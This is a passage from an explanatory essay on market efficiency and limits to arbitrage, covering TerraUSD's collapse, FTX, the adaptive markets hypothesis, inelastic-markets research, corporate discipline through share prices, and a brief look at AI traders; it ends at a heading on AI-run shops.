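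Some companies also hold bitcoin and have no duty to redeem their shares. The best known is Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, whose shares were worth about three times its bitcoin at their peak in November 2024. Such a premium can partly justify itself. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and 100 bitcoins worth $100,000 each, and the market values it at $20 million, twice what its bitcoin is worth. It sells 100 new shares for $2 million and buys 20 bitcoins. Each share now represents about 0.109 bitcoins instead of 0.1, so the old shareholders gain. The new shareholders, however, paid $20,000 per share for about $10,900 of bitcoin, and they profit only if later buyers also pay a premium.

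Short sellers could bet against these premiums by buying bitcoin and shorting the shares. Jim Chanos, a well-known short seller, made this trade against Strategy in 2025 and closed it that November, after most of the premium had disappeared. By then many smaller bitcoin-holding companies were worth less than the bitcoin they held.

### TerraUSD and Luna

TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to stay at $1. The issuers of most large stablecoins hold dollars or safe bonds in reserve, but TerraUSD relied on arbitrage. Its software would always exchange one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created Luna, a second coin. If TerraUSD fell to 95 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of Luna and sell the Luna for a profit of 5 cents. Her purchase would support the price of TerraUSD, and the exchange would destroy the coin she had bought.

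Liu, Makarov and Schoar, in *Anatomy of a Run*, used the public ledger to reconstruct the collapse of TerraUSD. Most of the demand for TerraUSD came from Anchor, a lending service that paid depositors about 19.5 per cent a year, when similar services paid 2 or 3 per cent on other stablecoins. Borrowers' interest did not cover this, and by April 2022 the subsidy that made up the difference had reached $6 million a day. Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion TerraUSD in existence.

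The collapse took about a week:

- On 7 May 2022, two large depositors withdrew nearly 400 million TerraUSD from Anchor. That evening Terraform Labs, the company behind the coin, moved 150 million out of a trading pool for unrelated reasons. Within minutes one of the two depositors sold 85 million there, the other soon sold 150 million, and the price briefly fell to about 97.5 cents.
- Terraform and an affiliated foundation spent about $2.5 billion on support over the next few days. The price stayed near $1 until the evening of 9 May, when the total value of all Luna fell to that of all TerraUSD. TerraUSD then dropped to 75 cents.
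- More holders exchanged TerraUSD for Luna and sold it. Between 11 and 13 May, the supply of Luna grew from less than 1 billion coins to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell almost to zero. TerraUSD ended below 20 cents.

Each exchange reduced the supply of TerraUSD, as intended, but it also diluted Luna, the asset that backed the rest. With Luna at $50, redeeming a million TerraUSD created 20,000 Luna. At $1 it created a million, and at 1 cent 100 million. Luna holders who expected this had good reason to sell first.

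Liu and colleagues point out that this spiral was not inevitable. If investors had understood from the start that TerraUSD was a claim on Luna, they would have valued Luna lower, and exchanges between the two coins need not have moved Luna's price. But discussions on social media suggest that many people valued the coins separately. When the coins' total values crossed, that may have been a signal for everyone to sell at once, much like the public events in Abreu and Brunnermeier's bubble model.

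Kurovskiy and Rostova (2023), in *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail*, argue that design flaws impeded the correction. For example, exchange fees rose once daily volume passed a limit, set at $293 million in February 2022 to deter manipulation. Redeeming Anchor's deposits at that rate would have taken 41 days. Higher limits might have kept TerraUSD closer to $1 for a few more hours, but they could not have made Luna worth enough to pay everyone. The $1 price before the run, which arbitrage had helped to maintain, was probably the real pricing error.

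TerraUSD had already lost its peg in May 2021 and recovered. Depositors seem to have taken the recovery as proof that the design worked, but American regulators later alleged that a trading firm had secretly bought TerraUSD to support the price.

Small investors lost a larger share of their money than large ones when TerraUSD collapsed, even though the ledger was public. Addresses with more than 10 million TerraUSD on Anchor lost an average of 26 per cent, while those with less than 1,000 lost 76 per cent. The large holders left first, and some small ones bought more as the price fell.

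### FTX and the October 2025 liquidations

Terra's collapse brought down several crypto firms and contributed to the failure of FTX, one of the largest exchanges. FTX had secretly lent customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. On 2 November 2022, CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had created. Only a small part of the FTT supply traded, so Alameda could not have sold its holding near the quoted price. A rival exchange, Binance, announced that it would sell its own FTT, and customers withdrew about $6 billion from FTX in three days. FTX stopped paying out withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

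Exchange risk had until then been a plausible reason for arbitrageurs to keep their positions small, and FTX's collapse showed how much they could lose from it. Galois Capital, a hedge fund known for correctly warning that Luna was badly mispriced, had about half its capital stuck on FTX and closed a few months later as a result.

Arbitrageurs can also lose their hedges when prices fall. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin dropped by more than a tenth, many smaller coins fell much further, and exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of leveraged positions within about a day. That figure is the size of the positions, and traders' losses were smaller. When losing traders could not cover their debts, some exchanges closed the winning positions on the other side, a practice called auto-deleveraging. An arbitrageur who owned a coin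 and had sold a future against it could have the future closed while it was making money, and be left holding the coin unhedged as prices fell.

The stablecoin USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance that day while it stayed close to $1 elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own market price, so the mispricing there caused further liquidations. The gap closed quickly, but many of the affected traders had already lost their positions. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

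In February 2026 Bithumb, a large Korean exchange, mistakenly paid out bitcoin in a promotion and briefly disrupted its own market, according to The Weal.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

Crepelliere, Pelster and Zeisberger (2022) found that price gaps between exchanges shrank greatly from April 2018 and became barely possible to exploit. Professional traders probably helped narrow them, although most large institutions arrived later. The timing also fits the end of the 2017 boom, since Makarov and Schoar had found that gaps open when bitcoin rises quickly.

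The futures gap also narrowed, from over 15 per cent a year in January 2025 to 5.4 per cent by about the end of the year, according to Amberdata, a data company. Short-term Treasury bills then paid 4.5 per cent. BitMEX's *The Crypto Carry Trade is Dead* attributes the narrowing to institutional money, although BitMEX is an exchange promoting other trades. Weaker demand for leveraged bets would have the same effect, so the test will be whether the gap stays small in the next boom.

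Price gaps have narrowed unevenly. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025) still attributes price differences between currencies to capital controls and other barriers, and the Korean premium reached 10 per cent years after gaps elsewhere had shrunk. Institutions seem to have reduced mispricing mainly where they can move money freely and redeem what they buy.

The size of these gaps is a poor guide to older markets, because crypto exchanges have had weak oversight, very low margin requirements and many inexperienced customers, and no rule guarantees a customer the best available price. The obstacles to arbitrage are more like those in older markets. Grayscale's discount closed once investors could redeem their shares, much as twin-share gaps closed when companies merged their shares, and futures arbitrageurs face the same kind of margin calls as hedge funds that trade Treasury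 bonds. None of these comparisons can show what bitcoin itself is worth.

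## Changes over time: efficiency as a result of who is trading

Cryptocurrency price gaps narrowed as professional traders arrived, which suggests that a market's efficiency depends partly on who trades in it. Andrew Lo, an MIT economist who co-wrote the study of the August 2007 fund losses, built his 2004 adaptive markets hypothesis around this idea.

### Rules of thumb and selection

In Lo's account, traders cannot work out the best strategy, so they use rules of thumb and keep the ones that seem to work. Suppose a trader makes money by buying shares that have just fallen sharply. Other traders copy her, their buying shrinks the profit, and some lose money and stop using the rule. Once enough have stopped, the rule may become profitable again. In an interview with CFA Institute (2017), Lo compared this process to natural selection among bacteria and sea slugs and said it determines how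 markets behave.

A market's efficiency then depends on how many traders compete in it, what kind they are, and how stable conditions are. Stability matters because a trading rule that suited the old conditions may lose money in new ones. *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks* (Qiu, 2026) models investors who expect only gradual change. Suppose the yearly reward for holding cheap shares drops abruptly from 6 to 2 per cent. These investors attribute most of the early shortfall to bad luck. If they close a tenth of the remaining gap between their estimate and the new reward each month, they still expect about 3.1 per cent after a year, and shares are mispriced in the meantime.

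The efficient-market hypothesis gives no reason for pricing errors to return once traders have learned to exploit them. Behavioural theories attribute errors to human psychology, which changes slowly, so they suggest that errors will last. Lo's hypothesis predicts that efficiency will rise and fall, and that strategies will fade and later revive. The fading of published anomalies does little to support Lo's hypothesis over the efficient-market view, since both predict that traders will remove errors they know about. A revival after traders had lost money and left would better distinguish the two.

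### Does predictability rise and fall?

The usual test measures how well past returns predict later ones over a moving window of years. In the 2004 paper, Lo calculated the correlation between one month's return on American shares and the next month's, using five-year windows from 1871 onwards. The correlation was closer to zero at times in the 1950s than in the early 1990s, so by this measure the market did not become steadily more efficient. *A wavelet analysis of inter-dependence, contagion and long memory* (2020) finds that predictability also comes and goes in emerging stock markets.

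This is weak evidence. A five-year window holds only 60 monthly returns, so the standard error of the correlation is about 1/√60, or 0.13. Even if the true correlation were always zero, the estimates would range from about −0.26 to +0.26. They would also seem to move in slow waves, because each window shares 59 of its 60 months with the next. Researchers must also choose the window's length, and *A Test of the Adaptive Market Hypothesis* (2012), a study of Japanese shares, points out that every moving-window method has this problem.

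Predictability can also change because investors require a higher return in bad times, which would not be a pricing error. The test also leaves out the hypothesis's central claim, that efficiency depends on who is trading.

### A market with three kinds of trader

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, studied that claim in a simulated market, using methods that biologists apply to competing species. The money invested in each strategy plays the part of a species' population. Traders can hold a bond that pays 1 per cent a year or a share whose dividends vary, and they follow one of three strategies:

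- Value investors estimate the share's value from past dividends. They buy when the price is below their estimate and sell short when it is above.
- Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen.
- Noise traders act mostly at random, though they lean slightly towards buying when the share is cheap. Half of any error in their opinion remains after six years.

Each strategy's wealth grows or shrinks with its returns. On average, the market drifts towards a point where noise traders hold 43 per cent of the wealth, value investors 34 per cent and trend followers 23 per cent. All three then earn 2.05 per cent a year, almost the same as the 2 per cent from holding the share.

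Near that point, Scholl and colleagues measured how each strategy's average return responds to the wealth of the others. The figures below, in percentage points, show the effect of moving one more percentage point of the market's wealth into a strategy:

| Strategy earning the return | More noise-trader wealth | More value-investor wealth | More trend-follower wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
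| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Every strategy earns less as it becomes more crowded, and returns to trend following fall the most. Each strategy also earns more when another grows, because no strategy has an advantage at the balance point, so extra money in one creates pricing errors that the other two can exploit.

These relationships change with the distribution of wealth. When value investors hold 55 per cent of the wealth, another percentage point of wealth held by trend followers lowers value investors' returns by about 0.02 points, while more value investing still helps trend followers. Scholl and colleagues compare this to predators and prey. A strategy can therefore be a good or a bad investment depending on who else is in the market, and a trader's past record may come from a mix of competitors that no longer exists.

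### Why selection is slow

The simulated market seldom stays near its balance point. After 200 simulated years, the distribution of wealth was often still more than 20 per cent away from it. Returns are so noisy that a poor strategy can gain wealth for decades by luck.

The time needed to confirm that one strategy is better than another, at two standard errors, is roughly

years = (2 / difference in Sharpe ratio)².

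The Sharpe ratio of a broad American share index is about 0.5. A strategy with a ratio of 0.6 would be a fifth better, but confirming the difference would take (2/0.1)² = 400 years. In the simulation, making wealth respond more strongly to returns did not speed up the process much, presumably because the extra money goes to lucky traders as well as skilled ones.

Mispricing depends on how wealth is divided among trading strategies. In one 200-year simulation run, the wealth of the three strategies explained 79 per cent of the variation in volatility and 33 per cent of the variation in mispricing. Volatility and mispricing were both higher when trend followers were rich and lower when value investors were rich. The most turbulent episodes came when value investors suddenly lost wealth while trend followers kept theirs.

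The model also shows another weakness in the moving-window tests of predictability, which could find the market most efficient when its prices were further from value. Daily price changes were least predictable when trend followers held about 40 per cent of the wealth, far more than at the balance point, because their trading removed a small pattern that dividends gave to prices. But mispricing was larger when there was more trend following.

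Scholl and colleagues call this a toy model. Its traders never change their rules or invent new ones, so it includes selection but hardly any learning. Learning might correct errors faster, but it does not always help. In Farmer's earlier model, presented in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, traders' efforts to maximize profit slowed the approach to efficiency, and patterns created by trend followers were harder to remove than those created by value investors.

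Real markets contain both groups, according to studies cited in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024). Measuring how they affect each other requires records of who traded with whom, which few researchers can obtain. But economists have used data on what different types of investor own to study how strongly today's investors trade against price changes.

### How far flows move the whole market

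The usual measure of this resistance is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which investors cut their holdings when the price rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) estimates an elasticity of only 0.2 for the American stock market as a whole, so an investor who sells $1 of bonds to buy shares raises the market's total value by about $5. In most standard models, the increase would be about 5 cents. Gabaix and Koijen call their view the inelastic markets hypothesis.

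A simple example shows how $1 could have such a large effect. Suppose one fund owns every share in the market, worth $80 in total, along with $20 of bonds, and must keep 80 per cent of its assets in shares. Clients add $1.25, so the fund tries to spend $1 of that on shares. Nobody else has any to sell, so the price rises. This makes the fund larger, so it wants still more shares. The price stops rising when the shares are worth $85 and the fund has $21.25 in bonds and cash, because $85 is 80 per cent of the $106.25 total. The attempt to buy $1 of shares has raised their value by $5, without any news about dividends.

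Gabaix and Koijen found that institutions tend to keep a fairly stable proportion of their money in shares. Hedge funds hold less than 5 per cent of the market and tend to sell in bad times. Arbitrageurs also have few substitutes for the market as a whole. An investor who thinks one technology company is too expensive can buy another, which helps explain why recent estimates of the elasticity of demand for single shares are around 1. De Long and colleagues likewise expected errors that affect the whole market to be the hardest to remove.

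Gabaix and Koijen estimated the elasticity using quarterly data from 1993 to 2018 on the holdings of different types of investor. Prices and purchases affect each other, so they looked for purchases by large investors that common causes, such as economic growth, could not explain. They then measured how prices and other investors responded to these purchases.

### Objections to the estimate

Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, show that one of Gabaix and Koijen's proposed methods can fail if researchers do not know how strongly common shocks affect each type of investor. Researchers usually estimate those effects from a large number of investors, but the data cover only 12 broad sectors. Hahn and colleagues still found evidence of highly inelastic demand when they used a method designed for small numbers of investors. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments*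 (2023) allows investors to differ in how they respond to prices and puts the elasticity at 0.05, which would mean an effect of $20 for each $1.

In *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026) raise a more basic objection. They argue that simple estimates of demand elasticity are badly biased when price changes are persistent or predictable, because investors' responses depend on what they expect to happen next. Suppose a share with a dividend yield of 4 per cent rises by 5 per cent. If investors expect the rise to reverse within a year, they have a strong reason to sell. If they expect it to last, the yield falls only to 3.8 per cent, and they have little reason to sell. Economists who see investors keep the share in the second case could wrongly conclude that they would also ignore a temporary mispricing.

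Risk can change too. Investors who absorb a large sale may find the asset riskier to hold, and so buy less of it than its higher expected return alone would justify. In a calibrated model, *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* finds that the measured response is about 40 per cent of the true one. If the same correction applied to Gabaix and Koijen's figure, it would raise the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5, still far below the roughly 20 in standard models.

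Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026) go further and argue that estimated elasticities reflect the assumptions of whichever model a researcher uses, so they cannot confirm that model. If so, no correction factor would solve the problem. Haddad, He and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing*, are less pessimistic but conclude that estimating the elasticity of a whole market takes several independent sources of change over time, not just comparisons between shares.

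Trading volume provides some separate evidence. In *Rethinking Volume*, van der Beck, Bretscher and Fu (2025) found that lasting changes in who owns which shares are small compared with the volatility of prices. So either investors nearly always change their minds together, or they respond little to prices. Gabaix and Koijen consider the first explanation implausible, though shared reactions to news could account for part of the pattern. Overall, there is a fairly good case that flows of money move the market much more than standard models predict, but the $5 figure is uncertain.

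Even if the figure is correct, it does not show that prices are wrong, because some investors may buy for good reasons. Gabaix and Koijen left the causes of the flows to later work.

### Do active traders make up for index funds?

An index fund buys shares in proportion to their market value, regardless of whether they are mispriced. Passive American mutual funds held $11 billion in 1993 and $2.8 trillion in 2020. If prices became less accurate as a result, the remaining active traders would have more errors to exploit and might trade more aggressively. In the basic Grossman–Stiglitz model, this response fully offsets the effect of passive investing on price accuracy.

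Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, used the shareholdings of American institutions to test whether investors trade more aggressively when others respond less to prices. Each investor faces different competitors in each stock she owns, so they could compare her behavior across stocks. They found that investors do trade more aggressively, but active traders make up for only about two-thirds of the lost elasticity of demand.

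In the simplest version of their model, an active investor's elasticity is

her own baseline − 3 × the market's average elasticity.

Suppose everyone starts with an elasticity of 1, so the baseline is 4, and 30 per cent of investors then become passive, which cuts their elasticity to zero. If the others did not react, the average would drop to 0.7. But a lower average makes active investors trade more aggressively. Their elasticity rises to 1.29, and the average settles at 0.7 × 1.29, or 0.90, so the market loses 10 per cent of its elasticity instead of 30 per cent. With the full range of shares and investors, Haddad and colleagues estimate that a 32 per cent fall in active investing over 20 years reduced the elasticity of demand for individual shares by 11 per cent.

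Research is costly and clients restrict what active investors can trade, either of which may keep them from fully replacing those who left. Some may trade less when others leave, because their orders then move the price more. As a check, Haddad and colleagues looked at shares that gained passive owners by joining an index, and again found that the remaining active investors left about a third of the change uncorrected.

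Many objections to Gabaix and Koijen's estimate could apply here too, because this method also infers elasticity from holdings and prices. The fall of 11 per cent is also modest. Haddad and colleagues found that shares with less elastic demand tend to have more volatile and less informative prices, but they do not conclude that index funds have made the whole market badly mispriced. They found that active investors' baseline elasticity rose until 2007 and then fell, ending lower than it began, perhaps because of changes in computing power and data.

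### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

Critics of the adaptive markets hypothesis complain that it can explain almost anything, since it can attribute a fall in predictability to traders adapting and a rise to changing conditions. Lo replies that the hypothesis, though mostly qualitative, has concrete implications: the reward for bearing risk should vary over time, opportunities for arbitrage should recur, and strategies should decline and revive. He regards the efficient-market hypothesis as incomplete rather than wrong, and thinks it describes markets well when their conditions have been stable for a long time.

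This answers only part of the criticism, because the implications do not specify when a strategy will revive or by how much. A stricter test would first measure the money behind a strategy and then predict its returns. It would count against the hypothesis if returns did not recover after most of that money had left, or if efficiency improved steadily whoever was trading. The work on index funds comes closest to such a test, since it starts with a measured change in who is trading. It finds that competition offsets only part of the change, which fits Lo's view better than the claim that competition offsets all of it, but ordinary theories of costly research also predict a partial offset.

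### When the traders are AI systems

Experiments with AI traders also suggest that results depend on the mix of participants. The shrinking benefit of upgrades in Shimao's simulation resembles crowding among trend followers. Saxena and colleagues found that a model could price an asset correctly when trading with copies of itself but join bubbles when trading with weaker models. Tests of one AI model at a time are therefore a poor guide to how a market would price assets if most of its traders were AI systems.

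## Corporate evidence: whether share prices discipline managers

A company receives no money when investors trade its existing shares, so a wrong share price changes what the company does only if managers, directors, lenders or potential buyers of the company act on it. Market discipline, the pressure that investors, lenders, customers and rivals put on a firm's conduct, depends partly on these reactions, as does any hope that investors will restrain AI-run firms.

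### How a share price reaches a manager

Managers probably fear a takeover most. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share under good managers but trades at $60 because its managers are bad. A buyer who pays $80 and replaces them gains $20 a share. But if noise traders push the price up to $105, no buyer can profit, and the bad managers keep their jobs. Good managers may also lose their jobs if noise traders push their company's share price down to $60.

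Directors can also dismiss a chief executive after the share price falls. In their review *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) explain why this discipline can fail even when investors are well informed. Suppose a company is worth $60 a share under a bad chief executive and $95 once the board replaces him. Investors who expect the board to act will pay about $95, and directors who look only at the price will see little reason to act. Bond and colleagues therefore distinguish prices that forecast a company's value from prices that reveal what decision-makers need to know.

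Many managers own shares in their company, so the price affects their wealth. Suppose a chief executive could spend $10 million on training that would add $15 million to the company's value. Because investors can't observe the training, they might raise their valuation by only $6 million. The company's market value would then fall by $4 million, and a manager who plans to sell shares soon would skip the training. Michael Jensen argued in 2005 that a badly overpriced company cannot earn enough to justify its price, so its managers may make reckless acquisitions or falsify its accounts to keep the price up.

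The share price also determines how much a company can raise by selling new shares. Accurate prices make it cheaper for companies with good prospects to raise money, while overpricing makes it cheaper for companies that will waste the money.

Finally, managers may learn from the share price. They usually know more about their company than any one investor, but investors as a group may know more about its customers and rivals. A manager who announces an acquisition and sees the share price drop may reconsider. However, she may also cancel a good project when the price drops because a fund had to sell shares for reasons unrelated to the company.

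### Evidence that managers respond to prices

In *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price*, Chen, Goldstein and Jiang tested whether managers learn from share prices, using data on 7,268 American companies between 1981 and 2001. If managers do, investment should follow the share price more closely when the price contains information they lack. The researchers measured such information by how little a share moved with its industry and the market, and separately by how much trading came from informed traders, which they estimated from imbalances between buying and selling.

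Investment was about 20 per cent more sensitive to price when either measure was at its 75th percentile than when it was at its 25th. For a company with $1 billion of assets, a $1 billion rise in market value went with about $31 million of extra investment the next year if its share price moved closely with others, and about $37 million if it did not. Investment was less sensitive to price when managers seemed to have more information of their own, as the learning explanation predicts. Companies with more private information in their prices also performed better afterward.

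Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures might reflect something else, and that prices containing more private information are not necessarily closer to fundamental value. *How Does Price Informativeness Affect Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price?* presents a model in which investment can become less sensitive to price as traders become better informed, so sensitivity is an imperfect sign of learning.

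The evidence on mergers is mixed. According to Bond and colleagues, a 1991 study found no sign that managers cancel acquisitions after a bad market reaction. A larger 2005 study found that managers do cancel, mainly when they can still back out and investors plausibly know something the managers don't.

Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1990 that the stock market has little influence on investment. Once they allowed for sales and cash flow, share returns explained little of the remaining variation in investment. They also noted that investment did not seem to rise sharply during the boom of the late 1920s or collapse after the 1987 crash. Bond and colleagues reply that rare responses can matter a great deal, because share prices may occasionally prevent a serious mistake even if they seldom add to what managers already know.

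Some evidence also concerns managers' pay. In 2001 American exchanges cut the smallest allowed change in a share's price from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent, which made shares easier to trade. Bond and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found company values rose as a result, especially where managers had stronger financial incentives. But the study measured value by market price, so investors may have paid more because the shares were easier to sell.

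If managers do respond to prices, short selling can be less profitable. Suppose a trader knows that a planned factory will reduce a company's value from $100 to $80 a share. She sells short at $100 and expects to make $20. If her selling alerts the managers and they cancel the factory, the shares are still worth $100 and she makes nothing. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang conclude in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* that investors may therefore choose not to trade on bad news, which then enters prices more slowly than good news.

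### Low prices and takeovers

Early studies found little connection between low share prices and takeovers. One reason may be that investors bid up the shares of companies they expect someone to buy, so likely targets do not look cheap. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in another paper called *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, tried to avoid this problem by studying price falls that had nothing to do with the companies themselves. When clients withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund may have to sell shares. Fund managers might choose which shares to sell based on what they know about the companies, so instead of using actual sales, the economists calculated the sales that the withdrawals alone would imply.

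These withdrawals seemed to depress prices for about two years. Edmans and colleagues measured each company's discount relative to successful companies with similar characteristics. An increase in the discount from the 25th percentile to the 75th raised the chance of a takeover bid in the next year by 7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 6 per cent. Without the correction for expected takeovers, the increase was 1 point.

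This result suggests that the threat of takeover is real, but also that it can affect managers who don't deserve it, since fund withdrawals caused the price drops. By the same reasoning, overpricing can protect bad managers.

The evidence has weakened since then. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that the standard measure of this selling pressure accidentally includes the share's own return in the same quarter. A company whose shares fell because of bad news could therefore seem to have suffered from fund withdrawals. After Wardlaw corrected the error, withdrawals had almost no effect on prices, and many published results no longer held. Berger (2019) found that selection bias explains apparent effects of fund-driven mispricing on investment, share issuance and payouts to shareholders. It is still plausible that cheap companies attract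 buyers, but the 7-point estimate now looks unreliable.

The possibility of a takeover may also discourage short selling. As *Market for Corporate Control as a Limit to Short Arbitrage* points out, a bid makes the target's share price jump, so someone who shorts a badly run company risks a sudden loss if a buyer appears.

### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Its main contractors were four large listed companies. The next day's newspapers reported that nobody yet knew the cause, and a presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that seals in Morton Thiokol's booster rockets had failed in the cold.

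Investors seem to have blamed Thiokol within hours. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, found that Lockheed and Rockwell fell by about 6 per cent in the first 20 minutes, while so many people wanted to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. The others then recovered much of their losses, but Thiokol kept falling:

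| Company | Share return on 28 January | Share of sales to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | −11.9% | 18% |
| Martin Marietta | −3.2% | 11% |
| Rockwell | −2.5% | 12% |
| Lockheed | −2.1% | 9% |

Maloney and Mulherin estimate that Thiokol's shares would have fallen by about 4.5 per cent if investors had expected only delays to the shuttle programme. The company's market value dropped by about $200 million, close to their later estimate of what the disaster cost it. Several brokers' analysts thought at the time that the market had overreacted. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a separate study, is more cautious about how quickly investors identified Thiokol and says they did so within days.

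Maloney and Mulherin could not find out how the information reached the market. Some people already knew about the seals, and Thiokol's engineers had recommended that NASA postpone the launch. But a random guess among four companies would be right a quarter of the time, and people are less likely to remember disasters where investors blamed the wrong firm.

The episode is also poor evidence that share prices prevent accidents. NASA and Thiokol had known about the seal problem for at least a year, but no fall in the share price before the launch pressed managers to fix it. Investors reacted quickly to the explosion because everyone could see it.

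### When wrong prices guide investment

Underpriced shares can lead a company to turn down good projects. In *When Does the Market Matter?*, Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003) studied companies that need to sell shares to pay for new investment. Suppose one of them needs $50 million for a project that will be worth $55 million. If its shares trade 10 per cent below value, it must sell shares worth about $55.6 million. This costs the existing owners about $5.6 million, more than the $5 million they gain from the project. A company with plenty of cash could go ahead whatever its share price.

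Baker and colleagues ranked companies by an index of how much they depend on selling shares. Investment was almost three times as sensitive to the share price in the most dependent fifth as in the least dependent fifth. A high price could also reflect good opportunities, so they checked later share returns. Investment by dependent companies was more strongly linked to poor returns over the next three years, which suggests that some of them had invested while their shares were overpriced.

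The main result may be weaker than it looks. Bond and colleagues report that Toni Whited and Tor-Erik Bakke reanalysed the link in 2010, allowing for errors in the usual measure of how highly investors value a company. Companies short of capital no longer showed extra sensitivity, but the link between informative prices and investment remained.

In Baker and colleagues' model, overpriced companies do not overinvest, because they can sell shares and keep the cash. In *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, Polk and Sapienza tested whether managers overinvest to please investors. If investors are too excited about a technology, a manager can raise the share price for a while by spending heavily on it, even if the project loses money.

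Polk and Sapienza used discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement and has not yet arrived as cash, as a sign of overpricing, because investors may overvalue them. Companies with high accruals invested unusually heavily, especially if they spent a lot on research or their shares traded often. Companies that invested unusually heavily later had low share returns. This fits the idea that managers invest to please short-term investors, but managers who were themselves too optimistic might also report generous profits and invest too much.

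How much mispricing harms the economy is uncertain. In a draft paper, Wang found that companies issue more shares when money flowing into mutual funds raises their share prices. But Wang's model, which accounts for how companies and investors respond to each other, implies that less capital goes to the wrong companies than earlier estimates suggested.

### Fraud that investors miss

Investors cannot punish misconduct they do not know about. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen's clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists, regulators and investors examined these companies more closely. For example, if this scrutiny had exposed fraud at 3 per cent of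 Andersen's former clients while normal scrutiny exposed it at 1 per cent of similar companies, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds.

On this basis, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about 10 per cent of large American listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a plausible range of 7 to 14 per cent. Even the closer scrutiny must have missed some cases, so the share that escapes detection could be higher. It could be lower if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, though the economists found little sign of that.

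Investors might know that one company in ten is dishonest, but not which ones, and pay slightly less for shares in every company. The market as a whole could then be priced correctly, but dishonest managers would be penalised no more than honest ones. In an earlier study of 216 alleged frauds, the same economists found that employees had exposed 17 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent.

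### Wirecard

Fraud can continue after short sellers expose it, as it did at Wirecard, a German payments company. In February 2016 two short sellers, writing as Zatarra Research, accused the company of fraud and money laundering. The shares fell sharply, then recovered and rose from about €40 to almost €200 by September 2018, when Wirecard joined Germany's main share index. Someone who had sold short at €40 would have had a paper loss of nearly four times the value of the original position.

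In early 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the share price dropped again. On 18 February BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned new short positions in the company for two months. It later filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists, on suspicion of market manipulation. Wirecard went on to raise €1.4 billion from bond investors that year.

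In June 2020 Wirecard's auditor could not confirm that €1.9 billion of the company's cash existed. The shares fell from over €100 to under €4 in just over a week, and the company filed for insolvency.

The ban alone probably did not keep Wirecard going, since it expired more than a year before the collapse. But it signalled to investors that the authorities suspected the critics more than the company. BaFin had some reason to worry about manipulation, because short sellers can profit from false rumours, but the ban also excluded people with a strong incentive to find the truth.

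### Harm to people outside the firm

Even a perfectly accurate share price reflects only what shareholders gain or lose. Suppose a company can save $20 million by leaving out a safety system, but that omission creates a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do $500 million of harm to the company's neighbours. The expected harm is $50 million. If courts would make the company pay for only a fifth of the damage, its expected payment is $10 million, and well-informed investors should value the company at $10 million more without the safety system. If it had to pay in full, they should value it at $30 million less.

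Thiokol's losses illustrate the difference. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that settlements with the astronauts' families cost the company $7 million, about 3 per cent of its total loss from the disaster. More than 90 per cent was lost profit on work for NASA, including a rocket contract that Thiokol decided not to bid on.

Broader studies find a similar pattern. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) examined 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misreporting their finances, and estimated that damage to their reputations cost them more than seven times as much as all their legal penalties. Investors and lenders who had been misled could demand better terms or take their money elsewhere. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value about equal to their legal penalties, with little sign of further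 loss from damaged reputations. In Britain, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) found that financial firms' reputations suffered when they harmed customers or investors, but not when they harmed third parties.

Larger legal penalties can therefore make share prices better at disciplining managers, but only up to the value of the company. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so if a firm worth $1 billion causes $50 billion of harm, they can lose at most $1 billion. The remaining $49 billion does not affect the share price, however well informed investors are.

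## Models and early evidence: market discipline over firms run by AI

Share prices influence human managers because managers fear dismissal or own shares. An AI system may have no job or shares to lose, so it is less clear how investors and competitors could influence a firm it runs. Evidence is still scarce because the best-documented AI-run businesses in late 2026 are small shops.

### AI shopkeepers

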